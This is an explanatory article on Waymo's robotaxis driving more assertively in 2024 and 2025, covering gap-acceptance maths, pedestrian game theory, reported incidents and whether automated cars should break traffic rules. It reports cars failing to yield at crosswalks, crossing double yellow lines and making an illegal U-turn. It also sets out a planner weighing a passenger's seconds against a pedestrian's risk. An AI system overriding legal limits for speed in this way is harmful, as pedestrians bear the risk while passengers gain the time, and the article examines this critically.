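# Waymo's more assertive driving and the debate over robotaxis following social road norms

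## Why very cautious self-driving cars cause trouble in traffic

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis, which are driven by software with no human driver in the car. It grew out of a self-driving project that Google had under way by 2009. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) reports that Waymo was providing about 400,000 trips a week in six metropolitan areas by early 2026. For most of its history, its cars had a reputation for waiting. In 2024 and 2025 they began to drive more like the people around them. The debate over whether that is an improvement starts with the trouble that waiting had caused.

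A traffic rule is a written legal duty, such as stopping at a stop sign. A social road norm is an unwritten practice that road users expect of each other, and it may add to a traffic rule or conflict with it. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* that when drivers change lanes in heavy traffic, the law forbids a collision but does not describe how they should make room or compete for it, so they rely on norms. On highways, the norm often conflicts with the law, because many people drive above the speed limit. A car that ignores a norm can confuse people even when it is driving legally. Wang and colleagues give the example of an automated car that waits a full three seconds at every stop sign, leaving the drivers around it to wonder why it does not move.

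Yielding means slowing or stopping so that another road user can go first. Traffic rules usually determine who should yield, but people also work it out through how they move. Assertive driving means taking one's turn, accepting smaller gaps and moving forward to show intent when a more cautious driver would wait. A driver can do all of this legally.

### What a longer gap costs

Consider a driver waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic, with no green arrow. The driver must choose how long a space between two oncoming cars has to be before entering it, a choice that traffic engineers call gap acceptance. One might expect a driver who wants a slightly longer gap to wait slightly longer. In fact the wait grows much faster than the gap. For traffic that arrives at random, the standard formula for the mean wait is

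E[W] = (e^(qt) − qt − 1)/q

where q is the number of vehicles passing per second and t is the shortest gap, in seconds, that the driver accepts.

The formula for the mean wait multiplies the average number of gaps a driver rejects by the average length of those gaps. In random traffic, the chance that any one gap lasts at least t seconds is e^(−qt), so a driver rejects e^(qt) − 1 gaps on average before accepting one. The rejected gaps are all shorter than t seconds, and their mean length is 1/q − t/(e^(qt) − 1). Raising t lengthens the wait because fewer gaps qualify and the rejected ones are longer on average.

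On a road carrying 900 vehicles an hour, q is 0.25. The last column of the table repeats the sum for a busier road.

| Shortest gap accepted | Share of gaps long enough (900 vehicles an hour) | Mean wait at 900 an hour | Mean wait at 1,200 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 29% | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| 7 seconds | 17% | 12 seconds | 21 seconds |
| 9 seconds | 11% | 25 seconds | 48 seconds |

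With four extra seconds of margin, the car at the front waits five times as long on the quieter road and six times as long on the busier one. This also delays the cars queueing behind it.

The formula assumes that vehicles arrive independently in a single stream, that the waiting driver takes the first gap that meets a fixed threshold, and that nobody in the stream reacts to the waiting car. In real traffic, signals up the road bunch cars together and leave longer gaps between the bunches, and waiting drivers accept shorter gaps as they lose patience. The figures are therefore a guide to how steeply delay rises, but they are poor at predicting the delay at any particular junction.

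The assumption that other drivers won't react matters most in dense traffic, where a merging driver may not find a big enough gap until someone makes room. Insurance Journal's *Driverless Car Accidents Pile Up As They Obey Laws* (2015) described a self-driving Cadillac from Carnegie Mellon University that had to join a highway near Washington and cross three lanes in 150 yards. Its sensors detected all the surrounding traffic, but its software could not rely on other drivers to let it in, and the human minder took over.

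Measurements from real streets confirm that automated cars have left longer gaps than human drivers do. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) used driving data published by Waymo and Lyft to measure gaps at junctions where every approach has a stop sign. A gap was the time between one vehicle leaving the point where two paths cross and the next vehicle reaching it. In the Waymo data, the gap averaged 4.1 seconds when one human driver followed another and 5.3 seconds when a Waymo car followed a human driver. Lyft's test cars were far more cautious, averaging 7.4 seconds against 4.7 for people in the same data. These gaps can be longer than the shortest ones drivers would have accepted, so they cannot be used directly in the delay formula. They do show that self-driving cars varied widely in how cautious they were, and that Waymo's were already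 closer to human drivers than Lyft's.

### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

Adding a few seconds of margin may change how other people behave, so the resulting delay may not be fixed. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, so if one driver is certain to swerve, the other has no reason to.

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, applied the game of chicken to people crossing the road. His summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), notes that pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even where pedestrians have the right of way, because they have far more to lose in a collision and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A car that reliably sees people and stops removes that doubt, so a pedestrian can step out whenever the car has enough distance to brake. Millard-Ball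 expected cyclists to do the same, and even other automated cars, which could cut in because the car behind would brake. In a passage quoted in UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, he compared the passenger's ride to a trip along a road full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children".

Even a small doubt about whether a car will yield can give a pedestrian reason to wait. Suppose the pedestrian would have to wait D seconds for the car to pass, a collision would be as bad as losing C seconds, and the car fails to yield with probability p. Stepping out is the better choice when pC is less than D. If the wait is ten seconds and a collision is as bad as losing a million seconds, a one-in-100,000 chance that the car keeps going makes waiting and stepping out equally good. If the car is certain to yield (p = 0), stepping out is better however short the wait.

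Millard-Ball's model assumes that pedestrians know which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self-driving cars into traffic jam hell* noted that his paper acknowledges this as an assumption, since people facing a mix of self-driving and human-driven cars may hang back if they aren't sure which is which. The assumption looks fairly safe for Waymo, because the sensors on the roof and sides make its cars easy to recognise.

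Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, had 27 volunteers each cross the path of a small self-driving vehicle 20 times. Whenever the vehicle and pedestrian were on course to meet, the software chose between full and half speed twice a second. The probability of slowing rose as they got closer but never reached 100%. Pedestrians went first in 57% of the contested encounters and the vehicle in 43%, so the vehicle avoided what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, in which a machine that stops for everyone makes no progress.

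The conditions were artificial, with a top vehicle speed of 0.2 metres per second, volunteers who had to place one foot in each floor tile, and an operator on board who could cut the power. The most telling result may be an accidental one that matches, on a tiny scale, the behaviour Millard-Ball predicted. The operator made three emergency stops, and each time the volunteer admitted to pushing on deliberately to test the operator and said they would not have been so aggressive without the safeguard.

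Drivers also respond to a car's habits. Broaddus and colleagues analysed a virtual-reality experiment in which 50 licensed drivers from New York City met an automated car at a junction with yield signs. The experimenters matched the speeds so that both cars arrived at about the same time. One version of the automated car always yielded, another never did, and a "contingent" version decided whether to yield in response to the human driver, using a model trained on encounters between people.

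| Automated car | Human went first, all trials | Human went first when the automated car had right of way | Human went first when the human had right of way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 151 of 199 | 54 of 75 | 61 of 75 |
| Responds to the driver | 116 of 200 | 34 of 75 | 52 of 75 |
| Never yields | 10 of 195 | 3 of 71 | 4 of 74 |

These counts largely reflect the programming, since a car that never yields will nearly always go first. They also show that the right of way had little effect on who went first when the car always or never yielded, and a large effect when the car was responsive. Even when the always-yielding car had the right of way, drivers went first in 72% of trials. At a junction where the right of way was ambiguous, they accelerated earlier when facing that car than when facing the other two. The experiment did not test whether people who meet the same cars every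 day learn to exploit them.

Rahmani and colleagues used street data to track which of two approaching vehicles was on course to arrive first, and looked for cases where a human driver started out behind and still took the lead. Human drivers did this to Lyft's cars more often than to Waymo's, which the researchers attributed to Lyft's more conservative driving. The two companies collected their data in different cities, so local driving habits could account for part of the difference.

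### Google's and Waymo's driving before 2024

Google ran into this problem almost immediately. In a 2009 test, one of its cars could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for other drivers to stop completely while they kept inching forward. *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, a New York Times article by Richtel and Dougherty (2015), describes the test in a passage quoted in The Week's *Google's driverless cars follow all traffic rules perfectly*. By 2011, the engineers had taught the car to edge forward when others did not let it take its turn. In the New Yorker essay *Auto Correct* (Bilger, 2013), Sebastian Thrun, an early leader of the project, explained this movement as a form of communication. In terms of the game, it gives other drivers a reason to doubt that the car will wait forever.

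The cars remained cautious in other ways. In July 2015 Chris Urmson, then the project's leader, called them "a little more cautious than they need to be". *Why Google wants its self-driving cars to drive more like you* (Groden, 2015), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that Google was redesigning them to cut corners, creep at stop signs and pause less often. They could already edge over a double yellow line to get round a parked car. Dmitri Dolgov, the project's principal engineer, told Insurance Journal that "driving is a social game" and that Google wanted the cars to be more "aggressive" in the way that safe, law-abiding people are. That November a police officer in Mountain View, Google's home town, pulled over one of the cars for driving at 24 miles an hour in a 35 mph zone while traffic backed up behind it.

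Press coverage at the time often blamed this caution for crashes, on thin evidence. Groden counted 12 rear-end collisions among the Google cars' 16 minor accidents and suggested over-cautious driving as a possible cause, which Google denied. One of the crashes that Insurance Journal described suggests a different cause. A Google car had stopped at a red light and was creeping forward to see whether it could turn right when the car behind it also rolled forward and hit it at 4 miles an hour. A human driver would have crept forward too, and the driver behind may have thought the car was going.

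On February 14, 2016, a newly taught social norm played a part in a collision that was at least partly Google's fault. Waymo's *Scenes from the streets* (2016), a monthly report from the project's Google days, describes what happened. Some right-hand lanes on El Camino Real, a main road through Mountain View, are wide enough for two lines of cars. A car waiting in the middle of such a lane to turn right blocks everyone behind it, so drivers hug the kerb and let others pass on the left. Google had taught its cars to do the same a few weeks earlier, although the vehicle code recognises only one lane there, as Templeton noted in *Google's crash is a very positive sign*. The car pulled to the right and stopped because sandbags around a storm drain were in its path. It then moved back towards the centre at about 2 miles an hour and hit the side of a bus passing at 15.

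The software had detected the bus and predicted that it would yield because the car was ahead of it. The test driver expected the same. A spokeswoman for the transit agency said that a bus "doesn't stop in an instant", according to a report preserved in the AI Incident Database. No one was hurt, including the 15 passengers on the bus. Google accepted some responsibility and changed the software to treat buses and other large vehicles as less likely to give way. Google had intended the car to hug the kerb, but the prediction about the bus was wrong. Assertive driving exposes a car to this kind of error because moving first is safe only if the other driver holds back.

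Two years later, people again complained about hesitation. In August 2018 the technology publication The Information reported that residents of Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was testing minivans, had grown tired of the vehicles. Several said "I hate them", according to Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018), a commentary by the consultant Brad Templeton. Many complaints concerned a left turn without a green arrow near Waymo's offices, the situation that the delay formula describes. Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble With Basic Driving Tasks* adds that The Information's report drew on five unnamed people with direct knowledge of the programme. Nobody published waiting times, so the scale of the problem is unknown.

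Templeton thought the trouble was timidity, and doubted that the sensors were to blame. Waymo's long-range laser scanner had a range of at least 200 metres. An oncoming car at 45 miles an hour takes about ten seconds to cover that distance, which is longer than any gap in the table above. Cars across the industry had become more timid after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona earlier that year. Making a car less timid annoys fewer of the people behind it but increases the risk of a mistake.

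By January 2023, when Waymo and Cruise were running cars without safety drivers in San Francisco, the complaints had shifted to cars that stopped altogether. Guzman (2023), in *Waymo and Cruise ditched safety drivers*, reported that a Waymo car had halted in an intersection just before nine one morning and held up traffic until staff moved it. Accepting shorter gaps would not have helped, because the car was not waiting for one. Waymo said that its cars stop for safety reasons and that such events were infrequent for the distance they drove. City officials counted 92 incidents in the second half of 2022, all involving Cruise.

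## How Waymo's driving changed in 2024 and 2025, and the company's reasons

When Waymo expanded from Phoenix to San Francisco, its cars met roughly 30 times as many pedestrians and cyclists. Ryan Powell, the company's head of user experience, gave that figure in a May 2025 talk, published as the Institute of Design's *Bonus* (2025). He said the cars had been "over yielding" at first, waiting for a lot to happen around them before they moved. He did not want them to be aggressive, but he thought they needed "a little bit of assertion" on dense streets to avoid holding up traffic.

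Two other Waymo managers confirmed the change that year. David Margines spoke to the San Francisco Chronicle, and Chris Ludwick spoke to the Wall Street Journal for *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Neither gave a start date, so the timing has to be estimated from what riders, reporters and police noticed. They usually could not tell whether they had seen a deliberate change or a mistake.

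### Crosswalks

The most systematic report came from Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist who lives in San Francisco. For a December 2024 Washington Post column and video, he took one step from the kerb onto a marked crosswalk and waited to see whether the approaching Waymo would let him cross. He did this more than 20 times, and the cars stopped about three times in ten.

Fowler could not work out why the cars stopped for him only some of the time. He tried crossing in heavy and light traffic, with a second person, and with one foot in the street, and each worked only sometimes. Darting into the street made the cars stop, but he did not think anyone should have to cross that way. Cars also passed him while he was stuck on a small median halfway across. Within one week he filmed more than a dozen cars that failed to yield, though none hit him.

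The test was so small that if the cars stopped in 6 of 20 independent attempts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. The road had a 35 mph limit, and many human drivers did not stop there either. Without a matching count for them, the test cannot show whether Waymo's cars were worse than people. It also cannot show that the cars had changed, because there was no earlier test to compare it with. Elsewhere in the city, some of Fowler's friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, while others found them too aggressive around schools.

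Waymo told Fowler that its cars look for "signals of pedestrian intent", such as forward motion, and also consider the speed and closeness of other vehicles. A car might not stop if the cars beside it don't yield. The company would not admit to breaking any law, but it acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars deal with pedestrians.

Fowler replied that California law requires cars to stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk, whatever Waymo predicts they will do. According to the state's driver handbook, pedestrians have the right of way in both marked and unmarked crosswalks. Waymo's approach makes more sense if a person who steps out and then stands still has not yet started to cross, but Fowler says he was already standing in the crosswalk.

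Phil Koopman, a self-driving car safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed with Fowler that the cars should stop. He suggested that they stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, because this might encourage other drivers to do the same. Waymo's point about adjacent cars reflects a real danger, because on a road with several lanes, a stopped car can hide a pedestrian from a driver in the next lane who is not stopping. But if every driver waits for the others to yield first, the pedestrian never gets across, and a large fleet that always stopped could help change the local norm.

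Several years before Fowler's test, Templeton (2018) described how crosswalks work in practice in *On crosswalks and safety driver interventions for robocars*. Pedestrians who step out have a legal right to expect traffic to stop, but sensible ones check that it is stopping before they go far. Drivers should slow down when someone is standing at the entrance. Templeton also thought that a car could be too cautious to coexist with traffic. An early Google car once stopped at a crosswalk for a parking sign about the height of a person, and the safety driver had to take over.

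Fowler's step and pause closely matches what Templeton considered sensible. But a pedestrian who pauses to check the car also stops moving forward, and Waymo's software uses forward movement as one sign of intent. The pedestrian and the car can end up waiting for each other, and the car, which is already moving, goes first. At Fowler's crosswalk, only a pedestrian who darted out could count on the car stopping, whereas Millard-Ball had predicted that people would take advantage of cars that always stop.

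Many people learned of the test through a stronger claim, that Waymo "admits that it trains its robotaxis to break the law" and follows "social norms" instead. A blog post, *Waymos don't stop for pedestrians* (2025), repeated this claim without quoting a full sentence from Waymo or naming a speaker. The phrase "social norms" doesn't appear in the long extracts of Fowler's column on Slashdot or in Ionescu's (2024) summary, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. It may be a fair paraphrase of Waymo's remark about adjacent cars, which describes following what other drivers do. But according to the column, Waymo did not admit to training its cars to break the law.

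In June 2025 the Chronicle reported that Waymos stopped at crosswalks had also begun to roll forward when a pedestrian had nearly cleared the road. SFist, a local news site that summarised the report, noted that many human drivers do this although it is technically against the rules. Marc Schreiber, a San Francisco resident, told the Journal that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had passed the front of it. He guessed that Waymo had reprogrammed its cars to be more aggressive. Waymo confirmed the general shift to both newspapers, but Ludwick would not discuss specific incidents of rule-breaking with the Journal.

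### Waymo's case for assertive driving

For the Chronicle's report, a reporter and William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, took three Waymo rides one Friday afternoon in May 2025. They watched the cars weave around cyclists in the Presidio and make difficult left turns in the Sunset district. Riggs, who had been documenting the cars' behaviour, saw "a lot more anticipation and assertiveness" than before. This was an informed impression, without counts of how often the cars had waited or gone ahead.

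Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the Chronicle that the company had expected assertiveness to involve a trade-off but found that it didn't. "Being an assertive driver means that you're more predictable", he said. If a car hesitates when it has the right of way, someone else may decide to go, and both may then move at once.

According to SFist, Margines said Waymo's own data showed that the more humanlike behaviours had made the cars safer, but the site had not seen the data. He also showed the Chronicle videos of Waymos claiming their right of way. In one, a Waymo was crossing an intersection in Austin on a rainy night when a sedan came out from behind a truck and into its path. The Waymo braked, swerved and tapped its horn. The video shows that the car could avoid someone else's mistake, but it offers little evidence about whether taking smaller gaps is safe, since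 the Waymo already had the right of way.

How predictable a car is also depends on what people have learned to expect from it. On *The Journal*, a podcast from the Wall Street Journal and Spotify, Bindley described arriving at a four-way stop at about the same time as a Waymo. She and her passengers expected it to wait, and they gasped when it went first. This would have been ordinary behaviour for a human driver, but it surprised people who were used to polite Waymos. Such surprise should fade as people adjust, although visitors and occasional pedestrians will take longer.

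Ludwick, a senior director of product management, gave Bindley a different reason. He said Waymo had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt the traffic around them. He called the change "really necessary for us to actually scale this up in San Francisco", where the streets get very busy. According to The Journal's *Are Waymos Driving More Like Humans?* (2026), Waymo had followed this strategy for some time and made the changes through regular software updates.

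Delays that are a nuisance with one car add up when hundreds of cars in a city drive the same way, and the cars can end up waiting behind each other. Ludwick gave no measurements of the delay, so it is unknown how much other drivers benefit.

More assertive driving also made Waymo's taxis more useful. Jennifer Jeffries had spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymos since May 2024, but until recently she would not take one downtown because they weren't agile enough. By December 2025 she thought they handled the trip at least as well as an Uber driver. Faster trips and less disruption are good reasons for a company to want assertive cars, but they do not support Margines's claim that such cars are safer. Crash data would be needed to support that claim.

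### Four-way stops, lane changes and passing

Waymo confirmed part of what people saw at four-way stops. Bindley was used to Waymos always letting the other driver go when two cars arrived together, but by late 2025 they often went first. At a four-way stop with several lanes in the Pacific Heights neighbourhood, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Going first when two cars arrive together can be legal, depending on which car is on the right, but setting off with the car in the next lane is harder to defend if someone else was due to go.

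In his talk, Powell said that the cars now nudge forward at four-way stops to show that they are about to take their turn. He called this "legible motion", a term from robotics and animation for movement that makes an intention clear. Google's engineers had taught their cars to edge forward by 2011, so the later change may have been in how readily the cars do this and how often they then proceed.

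A stopped car can't show through its movement what it will do next, and pedestrians told Waymo's researchers that they were often unsure. The company therefore added a light signal on the roof. At a stop sign, it indicates that the car has detected the pedestrian and that it is okay to cross. Waymo added the signal while it was making its cars more assertive with other drivers. The signal would not have helped Fowler, whose problem was with cars that hadn't stopped.

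Reports of lane changes are more ambiguous. In September 2025 Sophia Yen, a startup founder, was driving behind two Waymos in a two-lane San Francisco tunnel when both changed lanes at once, crossing in a zigzag. She compared them to "an aggressive, New York taxi driver". The manoeuvre startled her, but the article does not say that it was illegal or that anyone nearly crashed.

Bindley also reported that the car in Pacific Heights changed lanes without signalling, seconds after leaving the four-way stop. This is hard to reconcile with Margines's argument, because a driver who doesn't signal is less predictable. Since Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents, it is unclear whether the software made an error or treated the signal as unnecessary. Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that Waymo denied making its cars bend rules on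 purpose.

Riders had long complained about cars that would not go around obstacles. Jeffries was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She said Waymos now go around, sometimes closer to the other car than a human driver would, and that she had thought from the back seat, "that was really close". A car with sensors on every side may be able to pass safely with less room than a person would want.

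Ludwick confirmed that the cars will cross a double yellow line to go around a stopped delivery truck. Google's cars could already edge over a double yellow line to pass a parked car in 2015, though the article presented this as a new skill. As with the nudge at four-way stops, Waymo seems to have extended an old behaviour.

In 2024, a Waymo in San Francisco pulled into the oncoming lane to pass a group of people on unicycles and kept driving there. The company's statement to the Chronicle, quoted in the online discussion *Waymo illegal overtake into wrong-way driving*, said that the car had detected that a rider may have fallen and started to pass when the opposite lane was clear. It then stayed in that lane to avoid getting too close to the riders or cutting them off. A commenter in the discussion pointed out that the car stopped only when something blocked its path. Passing can be riskier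 than waiting because the car also needs a way back into its lane.

### The San Bruno U-turn and rolling stops

On a Friday night in late September 2025, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner pulled over a Waymo in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, after it made a U-turn in front of them despite a sign forbidding it. They were looking for drunk drivers and had just been talking about how Waymos were starting to drive more like humans. When his partner walked up to the car, a Waymo employee spoke through its speaker and was "really, really apologetic", Smithmatungol told Bindley.

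Under the law at the time, the officers could not ticket a car without a driver. Their department joked that its citation books have no box for "robot" (Sweeney, 2025, *Cops see illegal U-turn 'right in front of them'*). Waymo told a local television station that it was looking into the stop and that its system is designed to follow the rules of the road.

Waymo did not defend the U-turn as a sensible choice or explain what caused it. The most likely cause is an error, such as a missed sign or a map that lacked the restriction. A cautiously tuned car could make the same mistake, so the stop is poor evidence that assertive tuning leads to illegal driving. The stop still became one of the best-known examples of the new style, partly because of the timing of the officers' conversation.

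The evidence for rolling stops is weaker still. Cossette Drossler, who owns an accounting firm in San Francisco, told the Journal that a friend had described a Waymo making a "California stop", slowing at an intersection without fully stopping. Waymo replied that its cars are designed to come to a full stop, but a car could still have failed to do so. The account is second-hand, with no location or video, so it cannot settle whether this happened.

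Drossler makes rolling stops when she thinks it is safe, and she dislikes being stuck behind a Waymo that stops completely on an empty street. But she does not entirely trust the cars to judge the risk.

### Exaggerations in later reports

Some retellings made the change sound more reckless than the evidence supported. Wilkins wrote in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively* that the Journal had observed Waymos "running red lights", but Bindley's Journal article doesn't report that. Its subheading mentions cars "flooring it the second the light goes green", which is an abrupt start but not a red-light violation.

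Wilkins also blamed a Waymo's "new fearless streak" for its driving past a red light into a police standoff, but gave no evidence that the tuning was responsible. The Journal article contributed to this confusion by including a Waymo that killed a well-known neighbourhood cat among its examples of bolder driving, although nothing in the account shows that a more cautious version would have missed the animal.

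In another error, SlashGear's *Waymo's Self-Driving Taxis Seemingly Go Off The Rails In San Francisco* overstated Waymo's safety claim. It reported that the cars had 91% fewer accidents than human drivers, but Waymo's figure covered only crashes causing serious injury or worse.

### What stayed cautious, and what Waymo has not published

The change was also more selective than the comparison with New York taxi drivers suggests. Streetsblog California's *Op-ed* (2025) observed in November that Waymos stood out in traffic because they kept to the speed limit, while people often drove 5 or 10 miles an hour over it. Waymo had made its cars more assertive about taking turns and going around obstacles, but had not made them speed, which is the most common way American drivers break the law.

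The cars could still hesitate in unusual conditions. During a power cut in December 2025, they had to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops. They crossed more than 7,000 of them in one day, but some cars asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and a car can block the road while it waits for an answer. Waymo said in a statement quoted by Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, that replies were slow because so many requests arrived at once.

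Waymo has described its development methods only in general terms. In *To Invent Waymo, They Had to Reinvent PM*, chief product officer Saswat Panigrahi told Nikhyl that crashes are easy to count but that there was no ready-made measure of whether a car is driving well. Waymo built its own evaluation system and gave some product managers the sole job of improving it. These managers make the evaluation harder as the driving software gets better. Engineers could use such a system to reward a car for taking its turn promptly and penalise it for making another driver brake, but Panigrahi did not say how Waymo weighs the two.

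Waymo has not published the settings of its planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the car's path and speed. It also has not said which updates made the cars more assertive, or released the before-and-after comparison behind Margines's safety claim. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a Waymo now accepts a five-second gap in traffic where it once waited for a seven-second one, or how many extra near misses the company would tolerate to save riders a minute.

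## Whether a safe self-driving car should ever break a traffic rule

Ludwick's main defence of Waymo's new driving was that "road rules can even conflict with each other". He gave Bindley the example of a driver behind the stopped delivery truck, who shouldn't cross the double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic. This defence works only if the two rules really conflict. Drivers also break rules for other reasons, which it may not justify.

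### Four reasons for departing from a rule

Traffic rules can conflict. For example, a driver stopped at a red light with an ambulance behind may be unable to let it pass without crossing the stop line.

A traffic rule can also contain its own exception. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from the Uniform Vehicle Code, a model for US state traffic laws. The code forbids stopping in an intersection except when a driver must stop to avoid other traffic.

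Breaking a traffic rule can avoid a danger, as when a car crosses a line to miss a fallen cyclist. Courts may then accept a defence of necessity. D'Amato and colleagues quote a California judge who wrote, in a 1987 case about reckless driving on the way to a hospital, that nobody should have to "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". In Florida, the driver must have faced a real and imminent threat of significant harm and had no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided must outweigh the harm caused.

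Finally, some violations only save time or match what other drivers do, such as rolling through a stop sign at an empty intersection or driving 75 mph in a 65 mph zone because everyone else does.

A driver who rolls through a stop sign to save three seconds can't justify it by pointing to conflicting rules, written exceptions or necessity. Conflicting rules leave a driver with no lawful choice, but this driver could have stopped. A written exception makes only the acts it covers legal. The necessity defence requires the driver to be preventing harm, and even a few minutes' delay is not harm of that kind. The driver needs a different argument, such as that the rule is badly written or that nobody really expects people to follow it.

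### The delivery truck and the double yellow line

California's rules do not clearly conflict in the case of the stopped truck, which Ludwick presented as a conflict between rules. The state's Vehicle Code forbids driving to the left of a double yellow line, with exceptions for moves such as left turns into driveways but none for passing a stopped truck. Its ban on blocking traffic does not apply to drivers who have stopped to comply with the law. A car that waits behind the truck therefore seems to break neither rule.

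Some traffic codes allow drivers to cross the centre of the road to avoid an obstruction. D'Amato and colleagues say that under such a code, an automated car may count a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when reasonably safe. The same manoeuvre can be a violation in a state without this exception.

California has a further rule for automated cars, which *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues, 2025) quotes as it stood in 2022. Manufacturers had to certify that their cars were designed to obey the Vehicle Code "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. Waymo could rely on this exception if waiting behind the truck were dangerous, for instance because cars might run into the back of the queue. It would need evidence of that danger, since delay alone would not qualify.

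What follows illustrates a general method and may not match Waymo's unpublished design. Gerdes and Thornton (2016), in *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe planners that compare possible paths by adding up their costs. A simple version is

J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

where e(i) is the car's distance from its desired path at moment i and δ is the steering angle. The weights C₁ and C₂ determine how much each term matters. Raising C₂ makes the steering gentler, but the car strays further from its path.

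Engineers can program a traffic rule as a hard constraint, which rules out every path that breaks it, or as a weighted penalty, which makes those paths less attractive but leaves them available. Gerdes and Thornton simulated a car that met an obstacle on a two-lane road with a shoulder. The car stopped and stayed there when both edges of the lane were hard constraints, or when the penalty for crossing them was very high. With a lower penalty, it could pass on the left if nothing was coming, or use the shoulder if the other lane was too hazardous.

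One proposal is to make collision avoidance a strict rule but let the car weigh traffic laws against other goals, because people already weigh those laws against speed and convenience. Thornton's thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested such choices with a real vehicle on an obstructed road with a double yellow line.

For the delivery truck, a weighted planner could make a calculation much like that of the pedestrian deciding whether to step in front of a car. It would cross when

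k + pC < D

where D is the expected wait in seconds, p is the added probability of a collision, C is the cost of a collision in seconds, and k is the penalty for breaking the rule, also in seconds. The table uses invented values, with C at 10 million seconds and k at 60.

| Situation | Expected wait (D) | Collision risk (p) | Cost of crossing (k + pC) | Weighted planner | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
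| Long unloading, clear view | 180 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 seconds | Crosses | Waits |
| Truck about to leave, clear view | 30 seconds | 1 in 1,000,000 | 70 seconds | Waits | Waits |
| Long unloading, view blocked by a bend | 180 seconds | 1 in 50,000 | 260 seconds | Waits | Waits |

The weighted planner looks sensible here, but its choices depend on judgements that passengers and other drivers never see. If it also counted the delay to five cars queueing behind, each with one person inside, the total delay would rise from 30 seconds to 180 and the car would cross. The value of k is a judgement about how many seconds of delay justify breaking the law. At zero, only danger and delay affect the decision. As k grows, the line works more like a hard constraint.

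### A passenger's time and a pedestrian's risk

The same method gives a more troubling result at a crosswalk. Suppose a pedestrian has stepped off the kerb, stopping would delay the passenger by eight seconds, and driving on carries a one-in-10-million chance of hitting the pedestrian. With C still at 10 million seconds, the risk counts for only one second. The car would therefore drive on unless a 60-second penalty for failing to yield were added.

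The result can therefore depend on whether the software determines that the duty to yield applies. If it predicts that a person standing in the crosswalk does not intend to cross, it may drop the penalty and drive past. Fowler's crosswalk test cannot show whether Waymo's planner works this way, but it shows why predicting intent matters.

The calculation also adds together risks and delays that fall on different people. When a car crosses the centre line to pass a truck, its passengers share the danger of a head-on crash. At the crosswalk, the passenger saves time while the pedestrian takes nearly all the risk. Gerdes and Thornton warn that a car designed mainly to protect its occupants might give pedestrians little weight. The calculation ignores the pedestrian's time as well. If the pedestrian would lose eight seconds by letting the car pass, the two delays cancel out, and even a small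 risk is reason enough to stop.

D'Amato and colleagues avoid this trade-off by arguing that a car owes each road user a duty of care and may not breach it to help someone else. Koopman's proposal that cars stop for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk amounts to a hard constraint of this kind. It would delay passengers somewhat, and more if pedestrians exploited it, as Millard-Ball predicted.

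### Drivership and what society expects

A company that uses weighted costs needs some basis for choosing them. In Drivership, Waymo's general account of good driving, the standard is how well behaviour matches what society expects, in courtesy as well as safety. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, most of whom work at Waymo, set out the idea in February 2025. They distinguish three types of expectation, which the table illustrates with their example of a minor freeway collision.

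| Type | Definition | After a minor freeway collision |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | A belief that people will behave in a certain way | One driver flees and the other stays where the crash happened |
| Normative | A belief that people ought to behave in a certain way | Both drivers pull onto the shoulder |
| Furtherance | A belief about what people could do to improve the transport system | Both leave at the next exit before stopping, if their cars can still drive |

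Drivership is based on expectations about how drivers should behave that society widely shares and that cars can feasibly meet. Behaviour does not meet this standard just because it is common. Waymo's *Introducing Drivership* gives the example of drunk driving, which people expect to happen but do not think is acceptable. Under this framework, a manoeuvre must be safe to count as good driving, but it does not have to be courteous.

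The paper generally favours the law when it clashes with custom, but doesn't always require obedience. It says many drivers will break the speed limit but ought to drive at a safe speed, "anchored by the posted limit". It rejects using common human violations as a benchmark for how well cars obey rules. But it warns that a car with every rule hard-coded might do the wrong thing in an emergency or when a police officer gives directions. It suggests testing whether cars can follow the rules and then monitoring them on the road, with "acceptably low rates" of specified events as the target.

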